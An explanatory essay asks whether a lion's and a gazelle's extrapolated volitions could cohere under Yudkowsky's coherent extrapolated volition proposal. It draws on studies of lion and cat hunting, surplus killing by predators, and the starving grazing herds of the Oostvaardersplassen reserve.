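# Whether Predators, Prey and Parasites Could Share a Coherent Extrapolated Volition

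## What extrapolated volition is and when volitions cohere

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what goal to give a superintelligent AI, one that outthinks people in every field. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, then act on the wishes they shared, rather than carry out its makers' instructions one by one or follow a fixed moral code. The proposal concerns human beings. Including animals creates a problem even in a simple case. If a lion wants to eat a gazelle and the gazelle wants to live, the AI is supposed to do what both would agree on. Whether any such agreement exists depends on what "would agree" means.

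### Fred and the two boxes

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) set out the idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, written for the research organisation that is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A and B. Fred guesses A and asks for it, but the diamond is in B. Fred's decision is for box A, but what Yudkowsky calls his *volition* is for box B, because he wanted the diamond and was mistaken about where it was. Someone who knows where the diamond is and still gives him box A has done as he asked without helping him.

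An *extrapolated volition* is what a being would want if it knew more, thought longer and understood itself better. In the example of the boxes, the extrapolation is so small that hardly anyone would notice it. Yudkowsky makes it larger by turning Fred into a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence and asking him what code a well-meaning AI should run. Fred would need years of schooling, would have to answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and might become someone his present self would not recognise. Different possible future Freds would write different programs. But it is already clear that Fred would not want a machine that covered the solar system in paperclips, even though he has no idea what a paperclip is. An extrapolation can therefore leave the details unsettled and still clearly rule out a disaster, and much of the proposal depends on that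 difference.

Yudkowsky calls the procedure that extrapolates a volition the *dynamic*. It takes in knowledge about Fred, ideally a complete readout of his brain, and returns an estimate of his volition. Calling a program a dynamic doesn't guarantee that its output has any bearing on Fred, since the program could replace him with a potted plant and decode the waving of its leaves. Likewise, if extrapolating a lion produces an animal with nothing of the lion left in it, the procedure has estimated some other creature's volition.

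### Four ways of extrapolating

The essay describes four changes to the minds in question. "Knew more" covers the case of Fred and his boxes, where correcting his false belief changes his wish. "Thought faster" also covers thinking better. Yudkowsky's example is a person who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who after another week of thought would see and prefer a way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear.

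The third change, becoming "more the people we wished we were", can alter a person's motives. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts other people. An AI that could look into Fred's mind finds that he hates Steve and made up the reason afterwards. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred in him, he would be horrified at his earlier plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. The argument works only because Fred has wishes about his own wishes, which a gazelle probably lacks.

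The definition includes "had grown up farther together" because people form their views in the company of others. An AI that extrapolated each person in isolation would miss the arguments and social pressures that make people kinder, so it has to model how people would affect one another. Lions and gazelles also affect one another, but mostly through hunting.

*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on the AI explainer site Arbital, lists three ways to extrapolate a single mind: giving it more knowledge, having it consider more arguments, and giving it more self-knowledge along with some added self-control. The list leaves out the social part, although the AI still has to combine everyone's results at the end.

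### Spread, muddle and distance

Not every extrapolation gives a usable answer. Yudkowsky measures the difficulty with three quantities, which he calls ad hoc and expects to replace.

*Spread* is the degree to which an extrapolated volition is unpredictable. If Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, and the outcome depends on chance or something nobody can compute, his volition about bananas shows spread. *Muddle* is the degree to which a volition contradicts itself. Fred's volition is muddled if he would refuse a banana when given one and complain bitterly when not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated volition to the being's present self. At short distance, Fred would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At medium distance, he would need a long education before the answer seemed obvious, and at long distance it would make no sense to him.

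A lion might score well on the first two measures, since its wants are fairly predictable and it does not seem to have conflicting desires about eating. Distance is harder to apply, because a lion cannot understand any explanation, however small the step being explained.

### How much agreement is enough

CEV requires extrapolated volitions to cohere. Yudkowsky defines *coherence* as strong agreement, not countered by strong disagreement, between many extrapolated volitions that are each clear and predictable on the point at issue. A minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. Coherence increases as more people actively agree, and as they hold the wish with stronger feeling or a more settled philosophy. It decreases as more people actively object, though muddled objections reduce it less. It should also be easier to break coherence than to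 create it. Yudkowsky gives no formula for measuring coherence.

He does give reasons to expect that people would agree more after extrapolation than they do now. Many quarrels rest on factual errors or poor reasoning, and others on impulses that people would rather not have. Extrapolation removes some of each. He also thinks that hatreds cancel out, because Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other pull in opposite directions, while goodwill adds up, because people who loved everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, pull the same way. These reasons do not apply easily to predators and prey. The lion does not hate the gazelle, and its hunger does not seem to rest on a factual error.

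Yudkowsky uses *influence* to mean what the AI does to serve coherent wishes. The AI needs relatively little agreement to rule out a narrow range of possible futures, but a great deal to steer humanity into a narrow range. It should be slow to act on a "yes" and quick to heed a "no", and this difference grows with spread, muddle and distance.

He illustrates this with cheesecake. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's unimaginably distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could follow. That is a poor reason to urge people today to fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. An incomprehensible future self may be right that people will regret something, and heeding that warning usually takes little sacrifice, while obeying its positive commands could take a lot.

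A rule that favours objections over requests does not settle a hunt, because the gazelle can object to being killed and the lion can object to starving.

Yudkowsky soon made these rules optional. Later in the same essay, he writes that he had confused CEV as a first procedure for finding out what arrangement humanity wants with CEV as a pleasant world to go on living in. He decided that the rules on coherence and influence belong to the second, and that the first might include them only if they did not obstruct it. He worried that if every large change needs wide agreement, the programmers' first design becomes very hard to replace, and a rule of compromise is hard to abolish when abolishing it also takes a compromise. Anyone who applies the "yes" and "no" asymmetry to animals is therefore borrowing a rule that Yudkowsky had already made optional, though the underlying question of what the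 group would want remains.

### Where volitions do not cohere

The proposal does not force volitions to agree. Yudkowsky writes that the AI may find there is nothing humanity can be said to want. Where spread and muddle make the answer too uncertain, a young AI should not guess. It should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. He would allow a small search for a version of the question that has an answer, by varying how far the AI extrapolates and trying two orders of evaluation. If the search finds none, the attempt should fail openly.

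Partial disagreement is less of a problem. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an article on a discussion forum about reasoning and AI, includes a clarification by Yudkowsky. By "coherent" he means that the AI should act on the parts of wishes that cohere, not that wishes are guaranteed to cohere. Where an extrapolation could settle in several different places, the AI should keep acceptable options open and not make the choice itself.

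In Arbital's standard example, an AI finds that people coherently want to stay alive and not become raw material for a machine that makes paperclips, but that their wishes about pizza toppings differ widely. The AI should then stop the machine and leave the toppings alone. If it found no coherent wish even to escape the machine, it would be reasonable to conclude that the extrapolation method was badly chosen. Arbital also warns against revising the method too many times, because a version that finally passes after a dozen attempts probably still has flaws that nobody can see.

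The test for a broken method also works quite well for animals. A lion and a gazelle presumably both want to avoid the paperclip machine, so a procedure that found nothing in common between them would be suspect. Finding that they disagree about the hunt would not make the procedure suspect, because anyone would expect them to disagree about that.

Leaving things alone carries over badly to predators and prey. Nobody is hurt if the AI stays out of a dispute over pizza toppings, but if it stays out of the hunt, the gazelle dies whenever the lion is fast enough. The outcome without agreement (the baseline, in bargaining terms) therefore already favours the lion. Arbital's advice for a helper who can bring only one juice to two people who want different ones is to look for a juice both like. Failing that, the helper should find one that the first likes and the second does not much mind, and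 flip a coin or something similar to decide who wins. This advice works for juice, but it assumes that the loser can put up with losing.

Whether volitions cohere may depend on the resources available. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, points out that people can all accept a goal without settling every dispute, provided the outcomes satisfy them within those resources. Two people who each want an apple have no conflict if there are two apples, but may well have a conflict if there is only one. A superintelligent AI could supply a great deal of meat, which would help if the lion wants meat but not if it wants to hunt one particular gazelle.

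### Whose volitions count

The *extrapolation base* is the set of beings whose volitions the AI extrapolates and combines. In the standard version it consists of the humans alive now, but Yudkowsky leaves room to add animals later. He would have the programmers start with living people and let the extrapolated majority decide, when it rewrites the procedure, whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. He also lists keeping chimpanzees in cages among the ordinary practices that a wiser humanity might come to see as a crime.

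He starts with a collective because an AI that gave each individual its own wish would need a definition of "individual" and rules for how individuals affect one another, and any mistake in these would be permanent. A collective procedure can also hand power to individuals later, but the reverse is not possible.

He also sees a problem with extrapolating infants. Extrapolating a six-month-old baby from only what is in its own mind may produce a sort of super-infant, because the expectation that babies become adults is in their genes and their parents, not in their present psychology. He would let the rest of humanity have a say in what the infant grows into. Extrapolating a lion by itself would raise the same problem, and it is much less obvious who should have a say in what a lion becomes.

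People inside the base may care about animals outside it, which gives those animals some protection. Arbital gives reasons for keeping other mammals out of the base, but it also argues that vegans and animal-rights activists should not need to seize control of the AI to get their way. Few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so even a small group that strongly objects should be able to prevent it. This argument is about people who hurt animals, and it less clearly applies to a lion that hurts a gazelle, because the lion has a good deal to gain and some people strongly want wild predators to go on hunting.

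### Predators, parasites, parasitoids and wild animal suffering

Besides predators such as the lion, an animal's opponents include parasites and parasitoids. A *predator* is an animal that kills and eats other animals, normally many in a lifetime. A *parasite* lives in long-lasting bodily contact with a host of another species, feeds on it and harms it, usually without killing it. *Definitions of parasitism, considering its potentially opposing effects at different levels* (Rózsa and Garay, 2023) reports that textbooks share these points but otherwise disagree a good deal. A *parasitoid* is an animal, such as an ichneumon wasp, whose young develop in or on a host and normally kill it. According to *Beyond sex allocation*, a review of mating systems in parasitoid wasps, parasitoids kill as predators do, but each has only one victim.

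Rózsa and Garay describe a continuum from mild infection to certain death, along which a pair of species can shift over time and from place to place. Where a species falls on it affects what a compromise would have to look like. Many parasites can live while the host lives, so the two might at least share an interest in the host's survival, but a parasitoid's young cannot grow up unless the host dies. The dependence is also one-sided, since hosts do not need parasites.

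*Wild animal suffering* is the harm that wild animals undergo from predation, parasites, hunger, disease and weather. Several philosophers hold that it outweighs the pleasures of most wild lives. Browning and Veit (2023) dispute this in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*. They argue that death by predator usually takes minutes at most, that shock may dull the pain, and that the literature has largely neglected pleasures such as feeding and rest. They conclude that the negative view rests on intuition and that nobody has yet taken the measurements that could decide the question, but they do not claim to have shown that most wild lives are good.

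## A lion and a gazelle: what each would want if it knew more

Fred wanted the diamond and chose box A only to get it, so a helper could correct his choice without overruling him. Arbital gives an everyday version, in which a friend asks for orange juice and the refrigerator holds only lemonade. Someone who brings the lemonade is guessing why the friend wanted the juice. An AI extrapolating the volition of a lion chasing a gazelle would likewise have to find out what the lion wants from the chase, because the same chase could serve quite different ends.

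### What the lion might be after

The lion might want the gazelle dead. It might want a full stomach and value the gazelle only as a source of meat. Or it might want to stalk, chase and catch prey, whatever the result.

A few imaginary cases separate these wants. Suppose lightning kills the gazelle and a river carries off the body. A lion that wanted the gazelle dead has what it wanted, but a hungry lion still has nothing to eat. Suppose instead that the lion comes across a heap of fresh meat before it reaches the herd. A hungry lion can stop there, while a lion that wants the gazelle dead will keep going. If the lion chases and brings down a convincing dummy stuffed with straw, only a lion that wanted to hunt has gained anything, and even that lion may not have if it wanted to hunt a real animal.

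The effect of more knowledge depends on what the lion wants. If it wants food, it will change its plan when it learns of a better supply, and its extrapolated volition will no longer involve the gazelle. If it wants the gazelle dead, its extrapolated volition will still include that death however much it learns about other food, and no supply of anything else will reconcile the two animals. If it wants the hunt, the outcome depends on whether a substitute for the gazelle would satisfy it. Calling the lion off at the last moment would not be enough, since the gazelle would already have run for its life.

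The evolutionary function of hunting does not settle what a lion would want if it knew more. *Naturally-occurring tooth wear, tooth fracture, and cranial injuries in large carnivores*, a study of Zambian predators, explains that lions attack buffalo, which can injure them badly, even when smaller prey is available because a buffalo yields a lot of meat and cubs are more likely to get a share of a large carcass. These benefits explain why lions that hunt buffalo have left descendants, but they do not mean that a lion charging a buffalo wants descendants. An AI that treated reproduction as the lion's goal would be extrapolating from what natural selection favored instead of from what the lion wants.

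### Hunger and hunting in lions and house cats

We have to infer what a lion wants from what it does. If it hunts for food, we would expect it to hunt less after eating and to accept meat it did not kill. If it hunts for the sake of hunting, eating should make little difference to how much it hunts.

Wild lions mostly behave as if they want food. *Fear of Darkness, the Full Moon and the Nocturnal Ecology*, a study of lions in the Serengeti and the Ngorongoro Crater in Tanzania, used belly size to estimate how much they had eaten. Lions ate less when the moon was brightest. On the days around the full moon, observers saw them scavenge more often and kill in daylight more often. A lion short of food therefore eats what it can find, including animals that something else has killed.

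UCLA describes research led by Paula White on people who take meat from lion kills. Lions that lose a carcass this way have to hunt more often, with more stress, effort and risk of injury. This also suggests that lions want more than the death of their prey, since a lion that only wanted its victim dead would have no reason to hunt again.

There is also little sign that lions want gazelles in particular. According to *Do Lions Panthera leo Actively Select Prey*, lions kill wildebeest, Cape buffalo, gemsbok, giraffe and zebra more often than their abundance would predict, but gazelles are not on that list. The study leaves open whether lions choose these species or simply have more success hunting them.

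None of this separates the want for food from the pleasure or urge of hunting, because a wild lion seldom has a reliable supply of food without hunting. Domestic cats are much smaller than lions and hunt at far less risk, but people feed them every day and they still have the hunting behaviour of their wild ancestors. *Provision of High Meat Content Food and Object Play Reduce Predation* (Cecchetti, Crowley and colleagues, 2021) examined whether changing a cat's food or play would change how much it hunts.

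The trial ran in southwest England in the spring of 2019, and 219 households with 355 cats completed it. Each household had recorded at least one prey animal during a two-week preliminary period. For seven weeks, owners logged every animal their cats brought home. They then spent a week introducing a change and logged for five more weeks. One group switched to grain-free food whose protein came mainly from meat. Another group played with their cats for at least five minutes a day, pulling a toy on a line for the cat to stalk and pounce on, then giving it a toy mouse to bite and kick. Other groups used a puzzle feeder, which makes a cat work for its dry food, or a bell, or a brightly coloured collar cover that makes the cat easier for birds to see. A control group changed nothing.

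The table gives the change in prey brought home, relative to the control group and to the weeks before.

| Change in the household | All prey | Mammals | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meat-rich food | −36% | −33% | −44% |
| Daily play | −25% | −35% | no clear effect |
| Puzzle feeder | +33% | +49% | no clear effect |
| Coloured collar cover | no clear effect | no clear effect | −42% |
| Bell | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |

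The effect of the food suggests that some of these cats hunted because their usual diet lacked something. Cecchetti and colleagues could not say what, since the trial food differed from ordinary cat food in several ways. The puzzle feeder result also suggests that inadequate feeding can lead cats to hunt if, as they suspect, some cats could not easily get at their food and became hungry or frustrated. Hunger does not easily explain why the cats that were played with brought home about a third fewer mammals. Play added no food, and a few minutes a day would hardly have kept a cat indoors. Stalking and biting a toy therefore seems to partly satisfy some of what drives a cat to hunt.

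The size of these effects is uncertain. Owners knew which group they were in, and they counted only the prey their cats brought home. In two small studies with cameras on cats, the animals brought home 9 of 39 and 11 of 62 prey items and left or ate the rest. If better-fed cats killed as much but brought less home, the trial would have shown a drop in killing that never happened. Cecchetti and colleagues cannot rule this out, though they think it less likely. The finding on play is also disputed. *What the Cat Dragged in*, a study of British pet cats, cites another group's finding that play increased predation, and suggests that play may relieve the urge to hunt in some cats and sharpen the skills of others.

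Individual cats also differ. *Uncontrolled Outdoor Access for Cats*, a review of the risks of letting cats roam, describes a camera study in the southeastern United States in which 44% of roaming pet cats hunted during a week of filming, although the others had the same instincts and opportunity. We therefore shouldn't expect every lion to want the same thing if it knew more.

### Killing without eating

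Some wild carnivores kill far more than they eat, which is called *surplus killing*. Stuart's *The incidence of surplus killing by Panthera pardus and Felis caracal* uses the zoologist Hans Kruuk's definition. A predator kills an animal, but the predator, its young and its social group eat none of the carcass, although they could reach it and would usually eat that species. If hunger alone drove hunting, this should rarely happen.

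Surplus killing can happen on a large scale. Hombre, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Surplus Killing of Magellanic Penguins Spheniscus magellanicus by Puma*, counted at least 961 dead penguins in one breeding season on two small islands off Argentina that pumas can reach on foot at low tide. Most of the birds had neck bites, and the pumas had eaten little or nothing. Rangers saw an emaciated puma with a broken hind leg among the nests, so even an animal that badly needed food may have left its kills uneaten, although more than one puma may have been involved. Farther south, the University of Oxford's *Are returning pumas putting Patagonian penguins at risk?* gives an estimate of more than 7,000 adult penguins killed over four years, most of them only partly eaten or not eaten at all.

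Some explanations for such cases involve food, even though the cases look like the best evidence that a predator can want its prey dead. Stuart collected 104 incidents in which leopards in South Africa's Cape Province killed livestock. In 76 of them the leopards killed two or more animals, and once they killed 51 sheep and lambs. But in 44 of the surplus cases a leopard had dragged one animal away and eaten part of it. Leopards normally store carcasses and return to them even when the meat is rotten, and human hunters often interrupt that habit. *Fishing behavior in the red fox* describes a fox that killed many carp without eating them at once, probably because it was storing them for its mate and pups.

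The circumstances also matter, since penguins on their nests and sheep in a pen cannot get away. The International Wolf Center's *What is surplus killing, and why do wolves do it?* cites a case in Sweden where two wolves killed 40 reindeer in two weeks, eight of them on a night of heavy snow when the reindeer barely tried to escape. According to Discover Wildlife, surplus killing is rare, and wolves usually kill one large animal at a time and often eat more than 90% of what is edible. If wolves wanted reindeer dead for its own sake, they should also go to some trouble to kill them when it is difficult. Instead, close and helpless prey seems to set off a sequence of chasing and biting that a full stomach does not reliably stop.

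That leaves the question of what counts as a want. A person who sneezes does not want to sneeze, and an AI would be wrong to help them do it more. If the sight of a trapped penguin simply triggers a bite, the bite may be no more part of the puma's volition than a sneeze is part of a person's. If the puma seeks out such occasions and is worse off without them, there is a stronger case that it wants them. Brain research has not settled which account is right. *Neurocircuitry of Predatory Hunting*, a review of the field, reports that several brain areas involved in the motivation to hunt also play a part in eating, but two different drives can share a brain area.

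Big cats in zoos can live for years on meat that keepers bring them. A zoo lion may pace its enclosure because it cannot hunt, but it has also lost its range and most of its choices, and any of these losses could explain the pacing. Some zoos let cheetahs sprint after a mechanical lure, but a cheetah that gets meat at the end may be running for the meat. A better test of whether lions want the chase itself would offer a well-fed lion a choice between resting and chasing a lure that never led to food.

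### Extrapolating the lion in three steps

The lion could undergo, one at a time, the changes that Yudkowsky and Arbital describe. It would first learn that other food exists, then learn what the gazelle feels, and finally gain the capacity to judge its own wants.

A lion can know about other food without language, by coming to expect meat at a certain place every day. Something like this has happened to cats. *Evaluating the Effects of Managed Free-Roaming Cat Populations on Prey* examined chemical traces in the fur of 122 cats at a rural property in Canada, where people began sterilising the strays and feeding them regularly. Before the programme, the traces suggested a diet of wild prey. Afterwards they resembled those of indoor cats fed commercial food. Nearby mink farms closed over the same period, which may explain part of the change, and fur records only what a cat has eaten, so it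 would not show animals that were killed and left.

A lion that went through the same change would lose its reason to kill for food, and it would avoid the injuries that come with hunting. It would keep any desire to hunt for its own sake. It would still plainly be a lion, since lions already scavenge and walking to a feeding place is more of the same behavior. In Yudkowsky's terms, this would be a short distance.

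One way a lion could know more about what the gazelle feels is to have better information about its state, such as how frightened it is and how soon it will tire. This would give the lion no reason to stop, because it doesn't already care whether the gazelle is terrified. Learning where the diamond was changed Fred's choice because he already wanted the diamond. Better information might just make the lion a better hunter.

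The AI could instead make the lion feel the gazelle's fear as if it were its own, which would very likely put it off the chase. But this would give the lion a new motive rather than a new fact, and the AI could get the same effect by making the lion feel pain whenever it ran. A lion that only learned more facts would still be a lion and still hunt, but adding sympathy would start to turn it into something else.

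Arbital notes that the capacity to reflect also raises the question of which parts of the self should control which others. Fred's case offers a starting point, because his belief that hatred never justifies killing can overrule his hatred of Steve. A lion has a kind of self-control, since it can lie still in the grass for a long time before it charges. But it holds back in order to catch the gazelle, without considering whether it should kill it.

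Whoever gave the lion this capacity for judgment would also have to choose its standards. Standards drawn from the lion's own inclinations would probably approve of hunting. Human standards might condemn it, but that judgment would come from humans. Lions' feelings for one another are a more promising source. Lionesses in a pride nurse each other's cubs, so a lioness cares about some animals besides herself. If she could reflect, she might wonder why a cub's pain should matter when a gazelle's does not. People have widened their sympathies in a similar way. But she could equally conclude that the cub matters because it belongs to her pride, and nothing in the lioness as she is now makes either conclusion more likely.

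Yudkowsky's own account gives two reasons to distrust the result. First, he observes that uncertainty about what kind of person someone wants to be can affect hundreds or millions of that person's other decisions. Extrapolating a lion's volition would start with this uncertainty, so the spread of possible results could be enormous. Second, he wants the AI to ask whether a person would want a given desire to count before it works out what that person's volition favours. A lion has no opinion on whether its appetite for gazelles should count, and if the AI treated that as permission, it could drop any desire that got in the way.

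At this third step, the extrapolation is no longer recognisably the lion's. A hunter-gatherer who had learned to write an AI might be just as strange to his earlier self, but unlike the lion, he could argue at each stage of his education and refuse to go on, and he already has wishes about the person he wants to become. The lion also differs from an infant, who will ordinarily grow into a reflective adult without any help from an AI. Reflection may come in degrees across species, so the line need not be sharp, but a lion is far from a borderline case.

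### What the gazelle would want

A gazelle wants to escape the lion chasing it, to live with less fear, and to have enough grass. These wants raise the same problem of ends and means, but the problem gets less attention because people sympathise with an animal running away.

A gazelle seems to want more than for its terror to stop. If that were all it wanted, a death it never saw coming would satisfy it as well as an escape, and the AI could end the conflict with the lion by making every kill sudden and painless. But the gazelle also wants to graze and to stay near its herd or its fawn, and even a painless death ends these things. It probably has no idea of death, so it cannot make this connection. If it understood what it would lose, it would have a reason to avoid even a painless death, and that reason would come from wants it already has.

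With more knowledge, the gazelle would also know when a nearby lion had just eaten and was no threat, which would spare it some needless fear. It would want the lion to have another source of food, because a fed lion is less dangerous. But it would have to consider what happens to grazing herds when nothing hunts them, since hunger could replace the lion as the thing to fear.

Telling the gazelle what the lion feels changes as little as telling the lion what the gazelle feels. The gazelle might learn that the lion is starving and has cubs, and it would still run. If it were able to reflect, it could consider whether it wanted to be fearless, and might decide to keep some fear as long as there was any danger. It could also conclude that gazelles ought to accept some deaths so that lions can live, but this would be a theory of fairness, and the gazelle has no more to build one from than the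 lion has. It would still want to go on living after any of these changes that left it a gazelle.

### Food that no animal died for

The case for reconciling what the two animals want relies only on the first step of extrapolation, in which each knows more. If the lion hunts to eat, and somebody can make food that contains what a lion needs without killing anything, then a lion that knew about the food would prefer it to the risk of a chase. The gazelle would get everything it wants from the arrangement. Neither animal would have to care about the other or understand the bargain, just as Sarma's two people with two apples do not need to be friends. The lion and the gazelle would not strictly agree on anything, but their wants would no longer conflict, which is enough if the purpose is to find an outcome that neither would object to.

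Feeding a lion without prey looks chemically possible. Cecchetti and colleagues write that cats need specific nutrients, but not necessarily from specific sources. A cat needs a great deal of protein, along with vitamins A and D and several amino acids. A shortage of one of these, arginine, can kill it within hours, and a shortage of taurine damages its eyes and heart. Plant-based cat foods have often fallen short. Cats that got their protein largely from soya, for instance, had less taurine in their blood, so makers have to add it. These are failures of particular recipes, and a superintelligent AI could presumably write a better one. Lions have not been through the same tests, but there is no obvious reason why the source of the taurine would matter to a lion's body.

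Getting the lion to eat the food may be harder than making it. Even in the English trial, where the food was real meat, about half of the owners who answered the survey reported that their cats disliked the wet version, and four households dropped out of the analysis because their cats refused the diet completely. The trial food also came from farm animals, so feeding it to lions would spare gazelles but kill animals such as chickens. If chickens also belong to the extrapolation base, the AI has only moved the conflict from gazelles to them. The meat that zoos give to lions has the same problem.

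The larger difficulty is that the better-fed cats still brought home about 64% of the prey expected without the new food. No cat in the trial received both the new food and daily play, but if the two effects simply multiplied, cats given both would still bring home nearly half. Food alone might reduce hunting more in lions, which lose much more from a failed hunt. But anyone who claims that food removes the conflict has to assume that the rest of the urge to hunt would fade too.

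### Whether a lion's good includes hunting

Opponents of this solution can argue that a lion fed from a bowl no longer lives a lion's life. Its muscles, eyes and patience all serve the hunt, and on this view hunting is part of what is good for it, even when it has other food. They can add that no amount of learning will lead a lion to care about gazelles, because none of its existing wants could develop into that concern. If both claims are true, the conflict will last as long as the lion remains a lion.

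Biologists call cats "obligate carnivores" because their bodies need nutrients that their wild diet gets from meat. This does not support the claim about hunting, since a lion can get those nutrients without hunting, and lions that feed on other animals' kills show no obvious sign of missing out. The fact that evolution shaped lions to hunt does not settle the question either, because evolution also shaped them to fight other lions, often to the death.

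The cats are better evidence for the opponents' view. They responded to play that gave them no food, and some owners reported that their cats began asking for it. If lions are similar, a lion that ate well but never chased anything would probably be missing something it wants. That may not be a gazelle in particular, since a lure that dodged and fought back might let the lion stalk and catch something without frightening any prey.

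Extrapolation makes this solution less straightforward, because a lion that knew more would know that the lure was a lure. Fred wanted the diamond, and a perfect imitation would not have given him what he wanted even if he never found out. People play games knowing they are games, so a lion that wanted the chase itself could enjoy it without being fooled, but a lure would not satisfy a lion that wanted to catch a live animal. Adult cats tire of a toy after five or ten minutes, and the owners in the trial put the toys away between sessions to keep them interesting. This might mean that a toy does not fully replace a mouse, or only that cats like short hunts.

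The lion is probably indifferent to its prey, but this matters only where their wants still conflict. If manufactured food and a good lure satisfy the lion, its indifference does gazelles no harm. If part of what it wants is an animal that is really trying to escape, more knowledge will not remove the conflict. Any change of heart would have to come from the capacity for reflection that turned the lion into something else. An AI would have to weigh the lion's remaining want against the gazelle's life, and the result would depend on the AI's rule for combining volitions.

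## Grazing herds without predators at the Oostvaardersplassen

A gazelle that knew more would want the lion to find other food, but it would also want to know what happens to a grazing herd that nothing hunts. The Oostvaardersplassen, a fenced nature reserve near Amsterdam, is an unusually well-documented case. Cattle, horses and later deer lived there from 1983 without large predators. The herds grew until the grass could no longer feed them through the winter, and then animals starved, or wardens shot them because they were starving.

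### How the herds grew

Dutch engineers reclaimed the land from an inland sea in 1968, and planners meant to build industry on it. Correio Braziliense's *O experimento na Holanda que transformou santuário de animais* (2026) recounts that the wet ground instead attracted large numbers of geese, whose feeding kept the reed beds open for other water birds. Geese also need short grass, so managers brought in Heck cattle in 1983, small, hardy konik horses in 1984, and red deer in 1992 to graze it.

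The grazers were brought in to help look after geese and gradually became part of the reserve's purpose. This history comes from *Natural processes, animal welfare, moral aspects and management of the Oostvaardersplassen* (2010), the report of the second international commission on the reserve (ICMO2). In 1996 the agriculture minister classed the animals as wild, and Staatsbosbeheer, the state forestry service, took over the land and interfered as little as possible. The fence encloses about 5,500 hectares, but the herds can use only about 1,700 hectares of grassland all year. The original plan included a link to the Veluwe, which has more room, but the government dropped the link in budget cuts, according to DutchNews.nl (2018).

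Many animals died in the winter of 2005, and the public outcry led to the first commission. In 2006 it advised Staatsbosbeheer to provide more shelter and to shoot animals that had no prospect of surviving the late winter. After another hard winter in 2010, television showed starving animals and parliament had hay brought in. ICMO2 then recommended shooting earlier, before an animal had suffered for weeks. Wardens were to shoot a very thin animal unless food and weather were about to improve.

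A later advisory committee reviewed the years 2010 to 2014 and found early shooting workable, according to a letter to parliament in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications. The policy let the herds grow as large as the grass allowed, while sparing underfed animals the last stage of starvation.

### The winter of 2017–18

The winter that ended this policy was slightly milder than average, but February was cold. The reserve's official monitoring report, *Vegetatie, vogels, grote herbivoren en recreatie in de Oostvaardersplassen* (Cornelissen, Beemster and Kuypers, 2018), recorded 3,226 deaths among the large grazers from December through April.

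| Animal | Alive on 1 December 2017 | Dead by 30 April 2018 | Share that died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red deer | about 3,950 | 2,684 | 68% |
| Konik horses | about 1,050 | 467 | 44% |
| Heck cattle | about 230 | 75 | 33% |

Wardens shot 89% of the animals that died, but poor condition accounted for about 96% of the deaths, so hunger was the underlying reason for nearly all of them. Staff put out 600 tonnes of hay from the beginning of March to early May. The cattle and horses ate much of it and the deer ate less, which may partly explain why deer died at a higher rate.

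Passengers on the railway along the reserve could see the carcasses. In April 2018 a committee led by Pieter van Geel, a former politician, presented *Advies Beheer Oostvaardersplassen* (Commissie Van Geel, 2018), which sought a way of managing the grazers that the public would support. The province of Flevoland adopted the advice that July, with a target of 1,100 grazers in spring and a ceiling of 1,500 in autumn, after the year's births.

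Getting to that point took almost five years. Three nature organisations went to court, arguing that gunfire would disturb sea eagles and other birds, but they lost (DutchNews.nl, 2018). According to NL Times, Staatsbosbeheer had to shoot 1,400 deer in one later winter but shot only 157. It then planned to shoot more often and from places where the deer could not see the marksmen, which suggests that the deer had learned to avoid them.

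The herds reportedly reached the target in April 2023. NL Times' *After years of culling* gives about 500 deer and about 600 cattle and horses. The official count that October found about 860 deer, far more than a herd of 500 could have grown to in one summer, so the spring figure was probably too low. Deer in the marsh are easy to miss from a helicopter. By October 2024 there were about 870 deer, 375 cattle and 350 horses.

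These later counts come from Ottburg, Lammertsma and colleagues (2025), in *Wetenschappelijke review beleidskader Oostvaardersplassen*, a review by Wageningen Environmental Research. According to the review, up to 80% of the cattle could be very thin by the end of winter before 2018, and since then the share has stayed at about 15% or less. Hunger now kills fewer than 3% of the cattle and horses and fewer than 1% of the deer each year. The reviewers visited the reserve, but their conclusions rely on documents that the province and Staatsbosbeheer supplied. In November 2025 the province was still waiting for a final court ruling on whether shooting endangers the deer population in the long run.

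Wardens now plant trees, feed animals when necessary and limit their numbers. Correio Braziliense reports that some people would still prefer the old policy of no human intervention.

### Births and deaths in a steady herd

The deaths at the reserve follow from simple arithmetic. If a herd of 1,000 animals has 300 young a year and its size holds steady, 300 animals must die or leave every year:

births + arrivals = deaths + departures

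Suppose wolves kill 200 of those 300 animals, and accidents and disease kill the other 100. If the wolves disappear and the birth rate stays the same, the herd grows for a while because births exceed deaths. When it stops growing, births and deaths balance again, so something else must be killing the animals that wolves used to take. If the herd is larger by then, more animals die each year than before.

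In a steady herd that no animals join from outside, the average length of life, counted until death or departure, is the number of animals divided by the number of births a year. In the example this is 1,000 divided by 300, or about three years and four months, which is low because it includes young that live only a few days. If the wolves go and the herd settles at 2,000 animals with 600 births a year, the average stays the same. If the herd stays at 1,000 but has only 100 young a year, the average rises to ten years. Removing predators therefore lengthens lives permanently only if each animal has fewer young a year on average.

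Hunger alone can limit births, since badly fed females often fail to breed. The number of konik foals fell sharply in 2010, the year of the hard winter, and recovered in 2011. But births stay low this way only if the herd stays hungry.

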